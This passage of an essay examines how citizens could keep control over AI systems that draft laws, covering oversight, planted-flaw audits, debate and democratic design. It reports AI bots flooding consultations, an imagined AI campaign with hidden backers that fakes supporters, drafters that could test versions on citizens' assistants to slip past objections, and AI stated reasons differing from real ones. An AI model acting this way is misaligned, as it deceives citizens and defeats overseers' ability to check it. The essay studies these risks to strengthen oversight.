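In November 2026, a senior caseworker for Britain's Labour Party told The Guardian that AI had helped write half of the emails her office received, according to a summary in Kommersant (2026), a Russian newspaper. A complaint that takes seconds to write can still take an official half an hour to answer. Researchers call this general problem "agentic flooding". If the ombudsman received ten times as many complaints with the same staff, each would get a tenth of the attention. The bottling companies would suffer less than the family, because they can get a meeting.

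So far, self-represented cases in American courts take about as long as they did before ChatGPT, but by mid-2025 they were producing 158% more docket entries (filings, orders and other recorded steps) per court in their first six months. Judges must also check whether the precedents cited in these filings exist. By mid-2026, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 1,000 cases involving material invented by AI. Professional lawyers filed some of this material, but a person without legal training is less likely to spot a false citation.

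Consultations also face outright fraud. The British health department received 118,756 responses to a 2023 consultation on smoking and vaping and identified 90,835 as coming from bots (Bot Mutiny, *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation*, 2026). Almost all the bot responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. The department ignored them and went ahead with a ban, which 79.6% of the remaining responses supported (Black, *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?*, 2026). These bots only ticked boxes, nearly always for the same three questions. Bots that wrote a different letter each time would be much harder to exclude without also excluding real people.

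A campaign can work even when officials don't know who is behind it. In June 2025, Southern California's air-quality board voted 7–5 against rules meant to phase down gas heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 opposing comments, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists. A Los Angeles Times report reprinted by GovTech attributed the comments to CiviClick, a campaign platform that advertises its use of AI. The company's chief executive has denied using AI in this campaign, according to Canary Media's *Did Fake Comments Sink SoCal Clean Heat Rules?*.

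Comment counts can be inflated without AI. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, report that until September 2026 anyone commenting on a US regulation could claim to represent up to 999,999 people, and the official website would add that number to its public count. Journalists reported 500,000 comments on a rule that had received about 164,000. Petitions for a popular vote are harder to inflate this way because officials can check signatures against the electoral register.

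### The same tool, unequal influence

Even if everyone had the same AI, they might not have equal influence. Suppose officials give each side influence in proportion to the quality of its case, and the farmer's case starts at 1 and the bottling companies' at 9.

| Effect of AI | Farmer's case | Companies' case | Farmer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Adds 5 to both | 6 | 14 | 30% |
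| Doubles both | 2 | 18 | 10% |
| Doubles hers, triples theirs | 2 | 27 | 7% |

AI always improves her case, but it increases her influence only if it improves weak cases by a larger proportion than strong ones. Carpenter and colleagues give some reason for hope, since expertise explains much of wealthy groups' success and AI can partly supply it. But the companies can use AI too. In court, docket entries per case rose by 38% for people without lawyers and by 23% for people with them. The largest US law firms also earned 13% more revenue in 2025 with almost no increase in hours, so wealthy clients evidently still think lawyers offer something AI does not.

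Citizens might instead send AI agents to argue for them. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, asked 746 Americans to try three ways of dividing a budget between AI safety priorities. Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they personally joined a discussion with AI agents, 6.9 when an agent interviewed them and spoke for them, and 6.1 when a single AI took their views and decided alone. An agent could therefore be an acceptable stand-in for someone who has no time to take part.

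But the agents did not have equal influence. In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, an agent moved the result closer to its owner's wishes if the owner told it to write more or cooperate less. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude had the most influence and those on Mistral's model the least. Four in five human participants were at least moderately worried that people would manipulate such a system. Limiting how much agents can write would remove one advantage, and giving everyone the same model would remove another, but then one company's model would represent every citizen.

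In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue for keeping language models out of formal democratic decisions, partly because citizens' participation has value in itself. They see more promise in using the models to help people find information, form groups and hold leaders to account. On that view, an assistant could explain the water law to the family and help it contact other large households, but should not sign a petition in the family's name.

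### Petitions and campaigns run by AI

The popular vote requires organization on a larger scale. Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, imagines a European country in 2029 where an AI system with hidden backers drafts a citizens' initiative for mass deportations. The system directs volunteers to the people most likely to sign, sends each voter a personal message and fills online forums with invented supporters. The proposal passes with 58% of the vote. Altman fears a "permanent plebiscite", in which such campaigns follow one another too fast for public debate. Among other safeguards, he proposes labels on AI-made political content and a mandatory cooling-off period before each vote.

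Citizens in the model regime could not propose a deportation law, but the same campaign could strike down a law that protected immigrants. It could also defeat a tariff that includes a cheap block for each person by presenting the tariff as a gift to immigrant families. Altman's scenario is fiction, and it assumes that AI persuasion works about as well as its makers would like and that opponents barely use it. The tools he describes would also help the farmer, who has no party to find volunteers or likely signatories for her. But the bottling companies could afford to run them for longer, so limits on campaign spending might matter more than limits on AI.

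### When the challenger uses the drafter's model

The farmer may well ask a chatbot whether the water law treats her fairly. If the chatbot runs on the same model as the drafter, its answer is poor evidence. Training that led the drafter to undervalue small farms would probably have the same effect on the chatbot, which might sincerely tell her that the law is reasonable.

The maker's interests are a separate problem. Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence* argues that citizens don't really own their AI agents, because the companies that run the models can change the agents' behavior at any time. It asks whether an agent would faithfully pursue a complaint against the company that made it. In the model regime, a challenge to almost any law could embarrass the company that supplies the AI drafter.

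The essay also describes an experiment in which an AI gave sensible advice on shareholder votes but often reversed it after small changes in a proposal's wording. A drafter that knew which assistants citizens used could test different versions of a law on those assistants and publish the version they objected to least.

The farmer's questions could also reveal how much she would accept, which the AI drafting the policy would otherwise have to guess. If millions of people asked a chatbot from the company that made that AI whether a 20% price rise was worth fighting, the company could estimate fairly accurately whether they would accept the increase, unless the law denied it access to those conversations.

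A model from another company would be a better check, although it might have learned some of the same biases from similar data. An auditor could measure how independent it was by planting known faults in draft laws and counting how many each assistant found. An assistant that missed the same faults as the drafter would add little, even if another company had made it.

### Is editorial control more equal than before?

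AI has made it easier to start a challenge. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, apparent first-time filers submitted 79.4% of the complaints with signs of AI drafting and 70.2% of the others, so the apparently AI-drafted complaints were not mainly the work of a few habitual litigants.

It is less clear that the poorest people have benefited most. The share of self-represented plaintiffs who asked the court to waive its fee fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% afterwards. But the total number of self-represented plaintiffs rose by more than half over the same period, which implies that people who said they could not afford the fee brought roughly 30% more cases. Cases from people with somewhat more money grew faster.

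There is much less evidence that AI equalizes influence over the law itself. The gains in court are mostly in individual disputes, and no study yet shows that AI has helped poorer groups change regulations more often. For now, AI seems likely to make the ombudsman more useful to people like the family of seven, if his office can handle the volume of complaints. It will probably help less with the farmer's lawsuit.

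AI may help citizens more by alerting them to laws than by helping them contest laws, since they can't control laws they have never heard of. An assistant that knew a household's size and water use could read every new rule and warn the family about its allowance before the tariff took effect. It could also find the bottling exemption, which costs each household too little for anyone to look for it. To overcome Olson's problem, someone would still have to combine a few million claims of 2 each into one case, and the courts would have to agree to hear it.

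## Does citizen control survive if the drafter understands far more than its editors?

An AI assistant can help the farmer read the water law, but neither she nor the judge may be able to tell whether the drafter's groundwater model is sound. People have always relied on experts they couldn't fully follow. Tony Rost, who directs an organization that studies the governance of advanced AI, argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that this worked only because the experts were not very far ahead of them.

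### Checks that fail together

Theories of government, including Pettit's, take for granted that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. Rost calls this cognitive comparability. Contestation depends on it because citizens must be able to tell when someone is misusing power. The farmer can suspect a minister of favouring the bottling plants because she knows what favouritism looks like and could follow the minister's reasoning if she saw it.

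When the drafter understands only moderately more than its editors, one check can make up for another. If a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its governor, and the government can appoint someone else. These checks all need somebody outside the bank who can evaluate its work. If nobody could evaluate the drafter's work, people would learn nothing from its published reasons, and its overseers would not know what to ask or when to punish it.

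Suppose the courts, the ombudsman and the voters each miss half of all bad laws. If their mistakes are unrelated, one bad law in eight gets past all three. But if they all rely on the same understanding of groundwater, and that understanding is too limited to reveal the drafter's errors, they miss the same laws and half get through.

Rost considers the objection that his premises guarantee his result, since a government that nobody can understand will obviously fail any theory that requires citizens to understand it. He replies that his tests give mixed results for existing institutions. That is a fair defence of the tests, but he also calls a gap in understanding "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate well enough for the usual checks to work. The checks therefore fail by definition beyond that point. It is an open question whether a drafter of water laws would be beyond it, and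 for which parts of its work.

### Opacity and incomprehensibility

In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, when sentencing people, provided the judges received warnings about its limits. COMPAS was a fairly simple statistical model, but defendants couldn't examine it because its maker claimed it was a trade secret. Rost calls this opacity, meaning that people could follow the reasoning if it weren't hidden from them. A disclosure law can reduce opacity, and better tools for inspecting AI systems may reduce it further. Incomprehensibility is worse because people couldn't follow the reasoning even with full access to it.

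Rost expects a vastly superior AI to be incomprehensible, because it would lose its advantage if it had to reason only in ways that people can follow. But an answer can be hard to find and still easy to check. The drafter might find a tariff through a search that no human could repeat, and still show in plain steps that it raises enough money for the pipes without raising the family's bill. Rost accepts that his verdict would change substantially if the problem turned out to be opacity.

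Editors may run out of time to review drafts before they lose the ability to understand them. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before experts stop being able to understand it. In leading open-source AI projects, they found that people wrote fewer review comments per line as the output of code grew. Similarly, a thousand clear regulations a week could be as hard for a farmer to contest as one that nobody could understand.

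### Would a friendly superintelligence be a master?

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's theory to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at almost everything. His argument has three main premises:

- An agent dominates people if it can interfere in their choices without having to respect their interests, whether or not it ever does.
- A government's power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". It must justify itself in terms that citizens accept, and if it fails to convince them they must be able to stop it, in the last resort by overthrowing it.
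- A superintelligence could defeat any human attempt to limit its power.

Sparrow argues that a friendly superintelligence would still dominate us, since only its own wishes would protect us from it. A guarantee that it would never want to harm us would not be enough. The system would have to be unable to act against our interests, and he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit. People would have good reason to pander to it, much as pets do to their owners.

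In *Freedom, AI and God*, a reply in the same journal, *AI & Society*, Luck (2024) points out that the argument works equally well against God, who could also interfere in our lives without our control. Anyone who thinks it would be good if God existed must therefore reject one of the premises. Luck finds no relevant difference between God and a friendly superintelligence, and concludes that we should not want to be completely free from domination. He imagines a corrupted humanity about to attack any alien civilization that has a superintelligence or is close to building one. In that case, he argues, a superintelligence that could overrule us would be better than one that couldn't. He adds that parents rightly have some power of this kind over their children.

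This reply gives up on citizen control. Luck accepts that the superintelligence would dominate us, but argues that domination by an agent that interfered only for good reasons might be worth the loss of freedom. Such an agent is the kindly master again, and Luck is not confident that a real superintelligence would be like that. Unlike children, who grow up, citizens would also stay subject to such a system for life.

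The third premise is the one to question for the model regime. Sparrow himself calls it an "article of faith" in the literature on superintelligence. Citizens could still easily overrule a brilliant system that writes laws but doesn't command the police, count the votes or run the waterworks.

Citizens would need more than a constitutional clause to overrule the drafter in practice. If they rejected the water tariff, the officials who send out the bills would have to return to the old prices, even if the drafter's operators objected. The country would also need to be able to manage for a while with the drafter switched off.

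Voters would also need some way of telling which laws to reject. If they understood nothing and decided each vote by tossing a coin, the drafter would lose half its laws, but the laws that survived would be no more acceptable to citizens than the ones that failed. The drafter's power would be limited, but it would not be, in Sparrow's terms, hostage to reason. His conclusion therefore doesn't hold for a drafter that citizens can both stop and judge. It would hold for one that could talk voters into almost anything, even if it never broke a rule.

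### Judging experts without understanding them

Patients judge surgeons without being able to operate. They look at results, ask for a second opinion and listen to the reasons they get. Citizens could try the same with the drafter.

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority can be legitimate if people do better by following it than by deciding for themselves. They needn't understand its reasoning, but they must be able to assess its record. Rost sees two difficulties if the gap is very large. The AI changes so much that nobody can tell what would have happened without it, and it can anticipate and shape the measures by which people judge it. Both difficulties are real, though an independent hydrologist with access to enough wells would be hard to fool about the water level. But she would need years of readings, and even then a run of wet winters might explain the recovery.

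*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an earlier study that compared ways of overseeing a stronger AI in four games. For a given gap in ability, a debate between AIs, which gives the overseer a second opinion, worked best, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

People also find it hard to doubt an adviser who is usually right. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered difficult questions with help from GPT-4, which was right about 75% of the time. Reading its arguments for both possible answers made people more accurate when the AI was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second experiment, people researched the AI's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were false. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the bias comes from the people using it, and a drafter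 that was right 95% of the time would probably make it stronger.

The drafter's stated reasons may not be the ones that led to its choice. But a claim can still be worth accepting, provided someone can check the claim itself.

### Checking work that nobody could have produced

A fairly simple program can check work far beyond the understanding of the people who rely on it. In August 2026, a team of AI agents wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, the proof took 11 days and runs to 13 million lines, more than anyone will read. Lean confirmed that every step follows, and another program confirmed that the result matches the standard statement of the theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the only code people wrote was the one-line statement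 of the goal.

The checker must itself be sound. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a nonsense proof that Lean accepted because of a bug in how it handled text. The bug was outside Lean's core, and the proof's list of assumptions included an extra one. Anthropic's proof uses only the three standard assumptions, so it didn't depend on this trick.

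People can also do some checking themselves. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when a person with limited time can rely on small checks of a much stronger AI's claim, without seeing how the AI arrived at it. The person chooses what to check, rejects the claim if any check fails, and accepts it once enough checks pass.

Suppose the water law's revenue estimate depends on a published table of 10,000 entries, and an auditor checks 150 random entries against meter records. If 2% of the entries are false, she has about a 95% chance of finding at least one, however clever the author is. If only one entry is false, her chance is 1.5%. If she wrongly faults one correct entry in a hundred and never rechecks, a table with no errors has only a 22% chance of passing. The method also works only for claims that are definitely true or false, and these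 make up only part of a law.

| Part of the water law | What settles whether it is right |
|---|---|
| At the expected level of use, the prices raise the promised revenue | Arithmetic |
| The law is consistent with other statutes | Logic, once someone has translated the laws correctly and settled what vague words mean |
| Households use less water and the groundwater recovers | Measurements, years later |
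| Saving the groundwater is worth the loss of some farms | No agreed standard |

Legal consistency is harder to check than it sounds. Fermat's Last Theorem has a very long proof, but people only need to agree on its statement, which is short enough to read. In a law, nearly all of the text is what people need to agree on, because citizens might object to any definition or exemption and no one-line goal captures them all.

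The translation into code can also go wrong. *Law And Order* (2026), a paper on tax law, warns that a program can run properly while encoding a different rule from the statute. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) translates Texas statutes using nearly 200 logical terms, too many to check by hand at scale. Its method turns a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, then compares the two logical versions. If the first translation drops a condition, the later ones may omit it too, and the faulty version passes the check. The bottling exemption could disappear from the checked version this way while staying in the law.

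Work on finding contradictions automatically is at an early stage. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) tested one section of the US tax code and one type of inconsistency. Vague words are also an obstacle. For example, it may be unclear whether a "household" includes a grandmother who stays for half the year. *Closing the Loop* (2026) argues that court rulings gradually settle such questions, after which a program can apply the answers. But a new law may use new terms, and the deadline for challenging it could pass before any court has interpreted them.

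A gap in ability affects the last two rows of the table differently, though both look equally hopeless to check. The drafter may know far better than the farmer what will happen to farms, but it's not clear that it knows better how much farms matter. If someone can state the choice plainly, as a number of farms against a number of metres of groundwater, citizens can make it as well as they ever could.

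But the numbers in that choice come from forecasts, which can contain value judgments of their own. Setting the value of water in 2060 at a tenth of its value today, for example, partly decides the dispute between the farmer and her grandchildren. Rost's pessimism is therefore most convincing when applied to forecasts.

### Trials with planted flaws

The most direct way to test whether editors catch bad drafts is to plant known flaws and count how many they find. Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, come closest to the case of an AI drafter. Lawyers made small, plausible changes that stopped real statutes from working. In one statute, slightly narrower definitions legalized much of the conduct it was meant to ban. Six AI models compared the original and altered texts, and the best found the planted flaw 10% of the time, with a wide margin of error. Current models would probably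 do much better. Sadler and Sherburn expected human experts to outperform the models but didn't test any experts.

Newer AI reviewers have done well on scientific papers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. Because the systems missed different errors, the result mildly eases Rost's fear that checks will fail together, although nobody designed these errors to exploit shared weaknesses. The best system made 512 comments, and Litvak did not measure how many of those that didn't identify planted errors were false alarms.

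All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes a similar problem in legal drafting, where a reviewer can look up an invented citation but nothing in the text points to a precedent that the AI failed to mention. The paper concludes that reviewers can find an omission only by doing the work again. This is a little too strong, since someone who knows water law might notice that a tariff has no rule for leaks. Even so, editors are worst at finding what is missing from a draft, just as a veto is weakest against policies that nobody drafts.

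In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking AI ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If voters judged laws as accurately, and a bad law did as much harm as a good one did good, a veto would do slightly more good than harm when 80% of drafts were good, but more harm than good when 95% were. The experts also often failed to act on their doubts. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

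Nobody seems to have published a trial in which courts, ombudsmen and ordinary citizens look for flaws planted in AI-written laws. A useful trial would include an unjustified exemption, a slanted forecast and a missing alternative. It would record the flaws people found, the false alarms they raised, and which editors missed which flaws, since Rost predicts that editors will increasingly miss the same ones. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a test for AI developers that would also work here, in which the people responsible for AI-written work must explain it to an auditor without AI help.

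Such trials can use only flaws that somebody knows about. The strongest available AI could hide subtler flaws than a lawyer would think of, and people can often recognize a flaw once someone points it out, even if they would never have found it themselves. If the editors' catch rate did not fall as stronger systems hid the flaws, citizens would have good reason to trust the veto even when the drafter is more capable than the editors. A falling rate would give citizens some warning that they were losing control, provided someone kept repeating the trial.

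## Which changes of design would make citizen control stronger?

In the basic model, the median citizen wants to spend 40 million a year on water mains, but the drafter gets 70 million because she can only compare its proposal with a reversion point of 10 million. Designers could change what citizens vote on, who writes the draft, what follows a rejection, or who instructs the drafter. Many of these changes bring spending closer to 40 million, but all have drawbacks, and some put citizens back in the role of writing policy.

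### A right to amend

If citizens could change the number before the final vote, somebody would propose 40, and it would win. The same right would let the large family replace "per household" with "per person" in the tariff.

This right to amend can reduce the information available to the people who hold it. The US House of Representatives often stops its members from amending committee bills, even though a majority could insist on amending them. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, argue that free amendment discourages a committee from finding out the facts and revealing them, because members will use whatever it reveals to write a different bill.

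Suppose the mains are equally likely to be sound or failing, and only the drafter can find out which. The median citizen would want to spend 20 on sound mains and 60 on failing ones. Since she doesn't know which they are, she chooses 40. The drafter always wants to spend 25 more than she would if she knew, so it wants 45 for sound mains and 85 for failing ones. If citizens can amend the law freely, the drafter has a reason to report failing mains whatever it finds, because 60 is closer to 45 than 20 is. Citizens therefore ignore its report and amend the law to 40, which is always 20 away from what the median citizen would want if she knew the mains' condition.

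With a yes-or-no vote, the drafter can propose 30 when the mains are sound and 85 when they are failing, and citizens can trust the proposal to reflect the mains' condition. If the mains are sound, the drafter wants 45, which is much closer to 30 than to 85, so it has no reason to pretend they are failing. The median citizen accepts either proposal, and the result is on average 17.5 away from what she wants, so she is better off without the right to amend. Other outcomes are possible, depending on what citizens infer from a proposal they didn't expect. But if the drafter wants 40 more than she does, as in the basic model, she is better off with the right to amend.

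| | Sound mains | Failing mains | Her average miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she would want if she knew | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| Free amendment | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Yes-or-no vote, drafter wants 25 more | 30 | 85 | 17.5 |
| Yes-or-no vote, drafter wants 40 more | 30 | 100 | 25 |

This fits Gilligan and Krehbiel's general result that giving up the power to amend is worthwhile as long as the two sides don't disagree too much and expertise isn't too hard to acquire. *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (2018), a laboratory experiment, gave a legislature two biased advisers. The advisers still improved its decisions, but they passed on less information when their biases were more extreme.

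However, the House chooses its own restrictions and can lift them, while citizens in the model regime can't. A fairer rule would let citizens decide, perhaps by petition, which laws to open to amendment. Allowing amendments may also discourage investigation less when the drafter is an AI. A committee may not bother to investigate if others will rewrite its bill, but the state could require an AI drafter to survey the mains and publish the measurements in every case.

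*The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) makes a stronger case for yes-or-no votes, but it assumes that the deciding body can commit in advance to how often it will reject each possible proposal, which millions of voters can't do.

### A menu of drafts

The drafter could also offer several versions of a law. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) shows that a proposer who doesn't know what a veto player will accept may do this voluntarily. If the veto player is more likely to want a small change than a large one, the proposer can do best by offering everything between the status quo and its own favourite. Here that means any amount from 10 to 80, and the median citizen picks 40. In other cases the proposer offers only its favourite or a shorter menu. From a menu of 50 to 80, the median citizen would pick 50.

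The proposer gives the veto player less choice when she is more likely to agree with the proposer, because the risk of a veto is lower. An AI that could predict votes accurately would also face little risk of a veto, so the law would have to require it to offer a menu of options. Even then, a drafter that had to offer three amounts could choose ones close together, such as 70, 75 and 80, which would give citizens little real choice.

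In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), the legal scholar Nick Caputo suggests that human agencies using AI to explain their proposals should have to present credible alternatives, with the strongest arguments for each, and that people should be able to sue if they don't. The model regime could also reserve one place on the menu for a draft that the ombudsman or enough petitioners had ordered. The farmer could then get her ten-year phase-out onto the ballot. But a choice between three or more drafts can produce cycles, as the three water tariffs did, and the result may then depend on how the votes are counted.

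### Rival drafters

Suppose two companies supply drafters, and citizens choose between their proposals. One drafter aims for 80 and the other for 20. If they propose those amounts, 20 wins because it is closer to the 40 that citizens prefer. The first drafter would do better to propose 59, but the other could then win with 22. This competition continues until both propose 40. But if both drafters aim for 80, neither gains by undercutting the other, so both propose 70 and adding the second drafter doesn't help citizens.

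The same is true of advice. *A model of expertise* (2001) considers a decision-maker who consults two biased experts in turn. Consulting both never helps if they are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. If their biases are opposite, a long debate that allows rebuttal may bring out everything they know.

Agreement between like-minded drafters is therefore weak reassurance. *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (2021) shows how two experts with the same preferences can choose the investigation that suits them best and then report its result truthfully. Each confirms the other's report, but neither has a reason to suggest a more useful investigation. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) finds that even real rivalry has drawbacks, since it can restrain one source while pushing the other into costly misreporting.

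A state could assign one AI drafter to make the best case for spending and another to make the best case for thrift. It would be harder to ensure that they made different mistakes, because models from different companies may have been trained on the same faulty data. Their drafts could propose different budgets and still contain the same error about rainfall. The state could also pay a company each time its draft won. This would make companies compete even if their models tended to produce similar policies, but it would also reward drafts that merely sounded good.

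### A separate model for each group

Hofweber, Sudmann and Pournaras (2026), in *AI-Mediated Explainable Regulation for Justice*, propose using several AI models, each representing the preferences of one group with a stake in a regulation. A published rule would combine these preferences into a recommendation. People would enter their preferences through a website or phone app and could check how the system had used them. Hofweber and colleagues think giving the whole decision to a single large model would be worse than leaving it to a human regulator, because nobody could tell whether the model's stated reasons were its real ones.

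Choosing a decision rule involves choosing between values. Suppose ending the farm discount would benefit 70 people in towns by 1 unit each and harm 30 farmers by 3 units each. A majority vote would end the discount, but a rule that compared total gains with total losses would keep it, because the losses add up to 90 and the gains to 70. Under the proposal, citizens could at least see which rule decided the outcome. The system could also run again when facts or values changed and flag old regulations that no longer fit them, which would help with false negatives.

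Somebody would still have to define the groups. A single model for "farmers" would combine a tenant with the landlord who controls the well she uses. If people knew that the rule gave weight to losses, they would have a reason to exaggerate theirs. Nobody has built such a system for regulation yet. Hofweber and colleagues want it to advise human regulators, who might have to explain publicly why if they rejected its advice.

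### What follows a rejection

The closer the reversion point is to 40, the less spending the drafter can get. A reversion point of 38, for example, would limit it to 42. A constitution could therefore set the reversion point instead of leaving it to the drafter, perhaps at last year's spending plus inflation. This is probably the simplest change, but a comfortable reversion point also makes it easier to put off a decision while the mains get worse.

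Expiry dates address a different weakness, citizens' inability to propose the repeal of an old law. If every law lapsed after five years, citizens would get to vote on even a long-standing ban on emigration. But expiry doesn't reduce the drafter's bargaining power. If spending falls back to 10 when the law lapses, the drafter can get 70 again, unless citizens have changed their minds. The number of votes each year would also grow. A country that passed 20 new laws a year and renewed them all would hold 20 votes in the first year, 40 in the sixth and 60 in the eleventh.

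Limiting the drafter to one proposal a year on each subject would have kept it from getting the household block in two steps. Rules about the order of voting would not be enough. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) considers a procedure in which each proposal competes with the last winner. If the agenda setter has to fix all her proposals in advance, she can reach only policies two steps away, but if she can choose each proposal as she goes along, that restriction disappears. The drafter in the tariff example needed only two steps, so even having to fix its proposals in advance would not have stopped it.

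A limit would also stop the drafter from following a rejected proposal with a more ambitious one, a tactic that *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* calls leapfrogging. Suppose the drafter wants to add 70 to current spending and doesn't know whether the decisive voter wants to add 10 or 40. It offers 9 first. A voter who wants 10 accepts. A voter who wants 40 expects an offer of 70 next, so she rejects 9, because it is 31 away from what she wants and 70 is only 30 away. Her rejection reveals that she wants 40, so the drafter can then propose the full 70. If the drafter could make only one proposal, though, it might risk proposing 70 immediately, and voters who rejected a good law by mistake would have to wait a year for another chance.

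### A citizens' panel

Few people have time to study every draft, but a randomly chosen panel could do it for them. Its members could question the drafter, hear from independent engineers and notice omissions, such as a tariff with no rule for large families.

The panel would have more effect if it also chose the reversion point. Suppose citizens' favourite amounts are spread evenly from 0 to 80, so the true median is 40. The median of a random panel of 300 people would then fall within 5 of the true median about 97% of the time. If the panel's median became the reversion point, the drafter could almost never get more than 45.

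That calculation assumes that the panel's members think like the rest of the public. After weeks of study they might want 60, and a country that adopted 60 would be trusting them because they knew more, not because they resembled the public. The drafter would also have only 300 people to persuade, so the panel would need its own sources of information. A random sample may also not be the best examiner. Ambrus, Azevedo and colleagues (2013), in *Legislative committees as information intermediaries*, found that a legislature that needs information from a lobbyist can do best by sending a biased committee to get it. By loose analogy, the panel might need extra members who distrust the drafter.

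How much power such a panel has can vary widely. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, distinguish five steps beyond purely unilateral decisions:

- the panel gives advice;
- its decision takes effect unless the authority vetoes it under rules set in advance;
- its decision is binding;
- a binding process starts automatically when some condition is met;
- democratic bodies also decide when and how to use such processes.

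A panel's authority can also have a time limit, such as two years. Ovadya and colleagues warn against giving more power to a process that isn't yet good enough, for example because its members are badly informed. Automatic initiation looks especially useful for the model regime. If groundwater fell below a set level, a panel would meet without waiting for the drafter to propose anything.

### Rules for the drafter

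Citizens could also write the principles an AI must follow. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project, a roughly representative group of Americans suggested and rated principles for a chatbot. Anthropic edited the principles and trained a research model on them. Ovadya and colleagues report that the company later used one of the principles to train a model it released. Anthropic still decided what to do with the results. OpenAI and Meta have also experimented with public input.

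A state could go further and require companies to train every advanced model that operates there on a constitution written by its public. People could then read and debate the principles given to the AI that drafts policy, and those principles would come from their community rather than from one company's idea of universal values. Citizens would still need a way to check whether the AI had followed the principles, because publishing them wouldn't make its reasoning readable.

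Caputo offers such a check for American agencies by extending the procedures that already bind human officials. He knows how burdensome these can be. One recent revision of an air-pollution standard took three years to change a single number and came with a 200-page explanation. He proposes three additions:

- A *Model and System Dossier* would record what an AI system is for, where its data came from, how well it performs, how it has failed in tests and who is responsible for it.
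- A *material-model-change trigger* would treat an update that substantially altered outcomes as a change in the rule itself. The agency would have to give public notice and explain the effects.
- Under *deference to audit*, courts would presume that the technical parts of a decision were reasonable if the system had passed a proper audit. Challengers could still win by finding a specific flaw.

The trigger would help address a firm's power to change the drafter while leaving its mandate the same. Auditors could give the old and new versions the same hundred briefs and see whether farm prices changed. Deference to audit has a less clear benefit for the farmer, who would get better evidence but face a judge already inclined to trust the system.

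Broughel objects that an AI system's stated reasons may not be the real ones, so Caputo would rather audit the system's behaviour than rely on its explanations. His scheme depends on audits needing far fewer resources than the work they examine. He concedes that if the resources needed grow as fast as the models' complexity, the dossier will only add more paperwork.

### Making citizens authors again

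None of these audits would put the tenant farmer's law on the ballot. The most direct remedy is to let citizens propose laws. They could then put 40 to a vote, or order the drafter to write the tenancy law. An AI might write it in minutes, so petitioners would no longer need lawyers to turn an idea into a bill. But voters would have more proposals to consider, and a majority could impose new restrictions on a minority, as Swiss voters did when they banned new minarets.

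An elected body with power over the mandate could achieve a similar result by changing the drafter's target from 80 to 40. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on the American rule that Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. He suggests delegating to AI only for specific purposes, keeping some decisions for humans, and requiring reasons and public comment. His advice is about regulating AI, but it also fits a drafter of water laws. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) adds that everyone responsible for such a system should answer to elected officials. To withdraw the mandate, the elected body would also need a spare drafter or enough human staff.

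| Change | Spending on the mains | Who writes the law or sets its goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | The drafter, under a fixed mandate |
| Expiry dates or limits on proposals | 70, unless views change | No change |
| Reversion point of 30 | 50 | No change |
| Full menu | 40 | The drafter writes every option |
| Rival drafters | 40 with opposed aims, 70 with shared ones | The drafters |
| Panel sets the reversion point | Usually 45 or less | A random sample writes the fallback |
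| Free amendment | 40, even if the facts call for 20 or 60 | Citizens write part of the text |
| Citizen proposals | 40 | Citizens |
| Elected mandate | 40 if the mandate follows the median citizen | Elected representatives set the goal |

The changes listed up to and including rival drafters repair the existing regime, because citizens still only choose among texts written by machines. The last three replace it with one in which citizens or their representatives also write policy. A panel that writes the fallback policy is partly an author too. The repairs could work quite well for water mains, where the drafter is pursuing some change and needs consent to make it. They do much less for the tenant farmer, since neither a milder fallback policy nor a longer menu gives the drafter an incentive to propose the law she needs.
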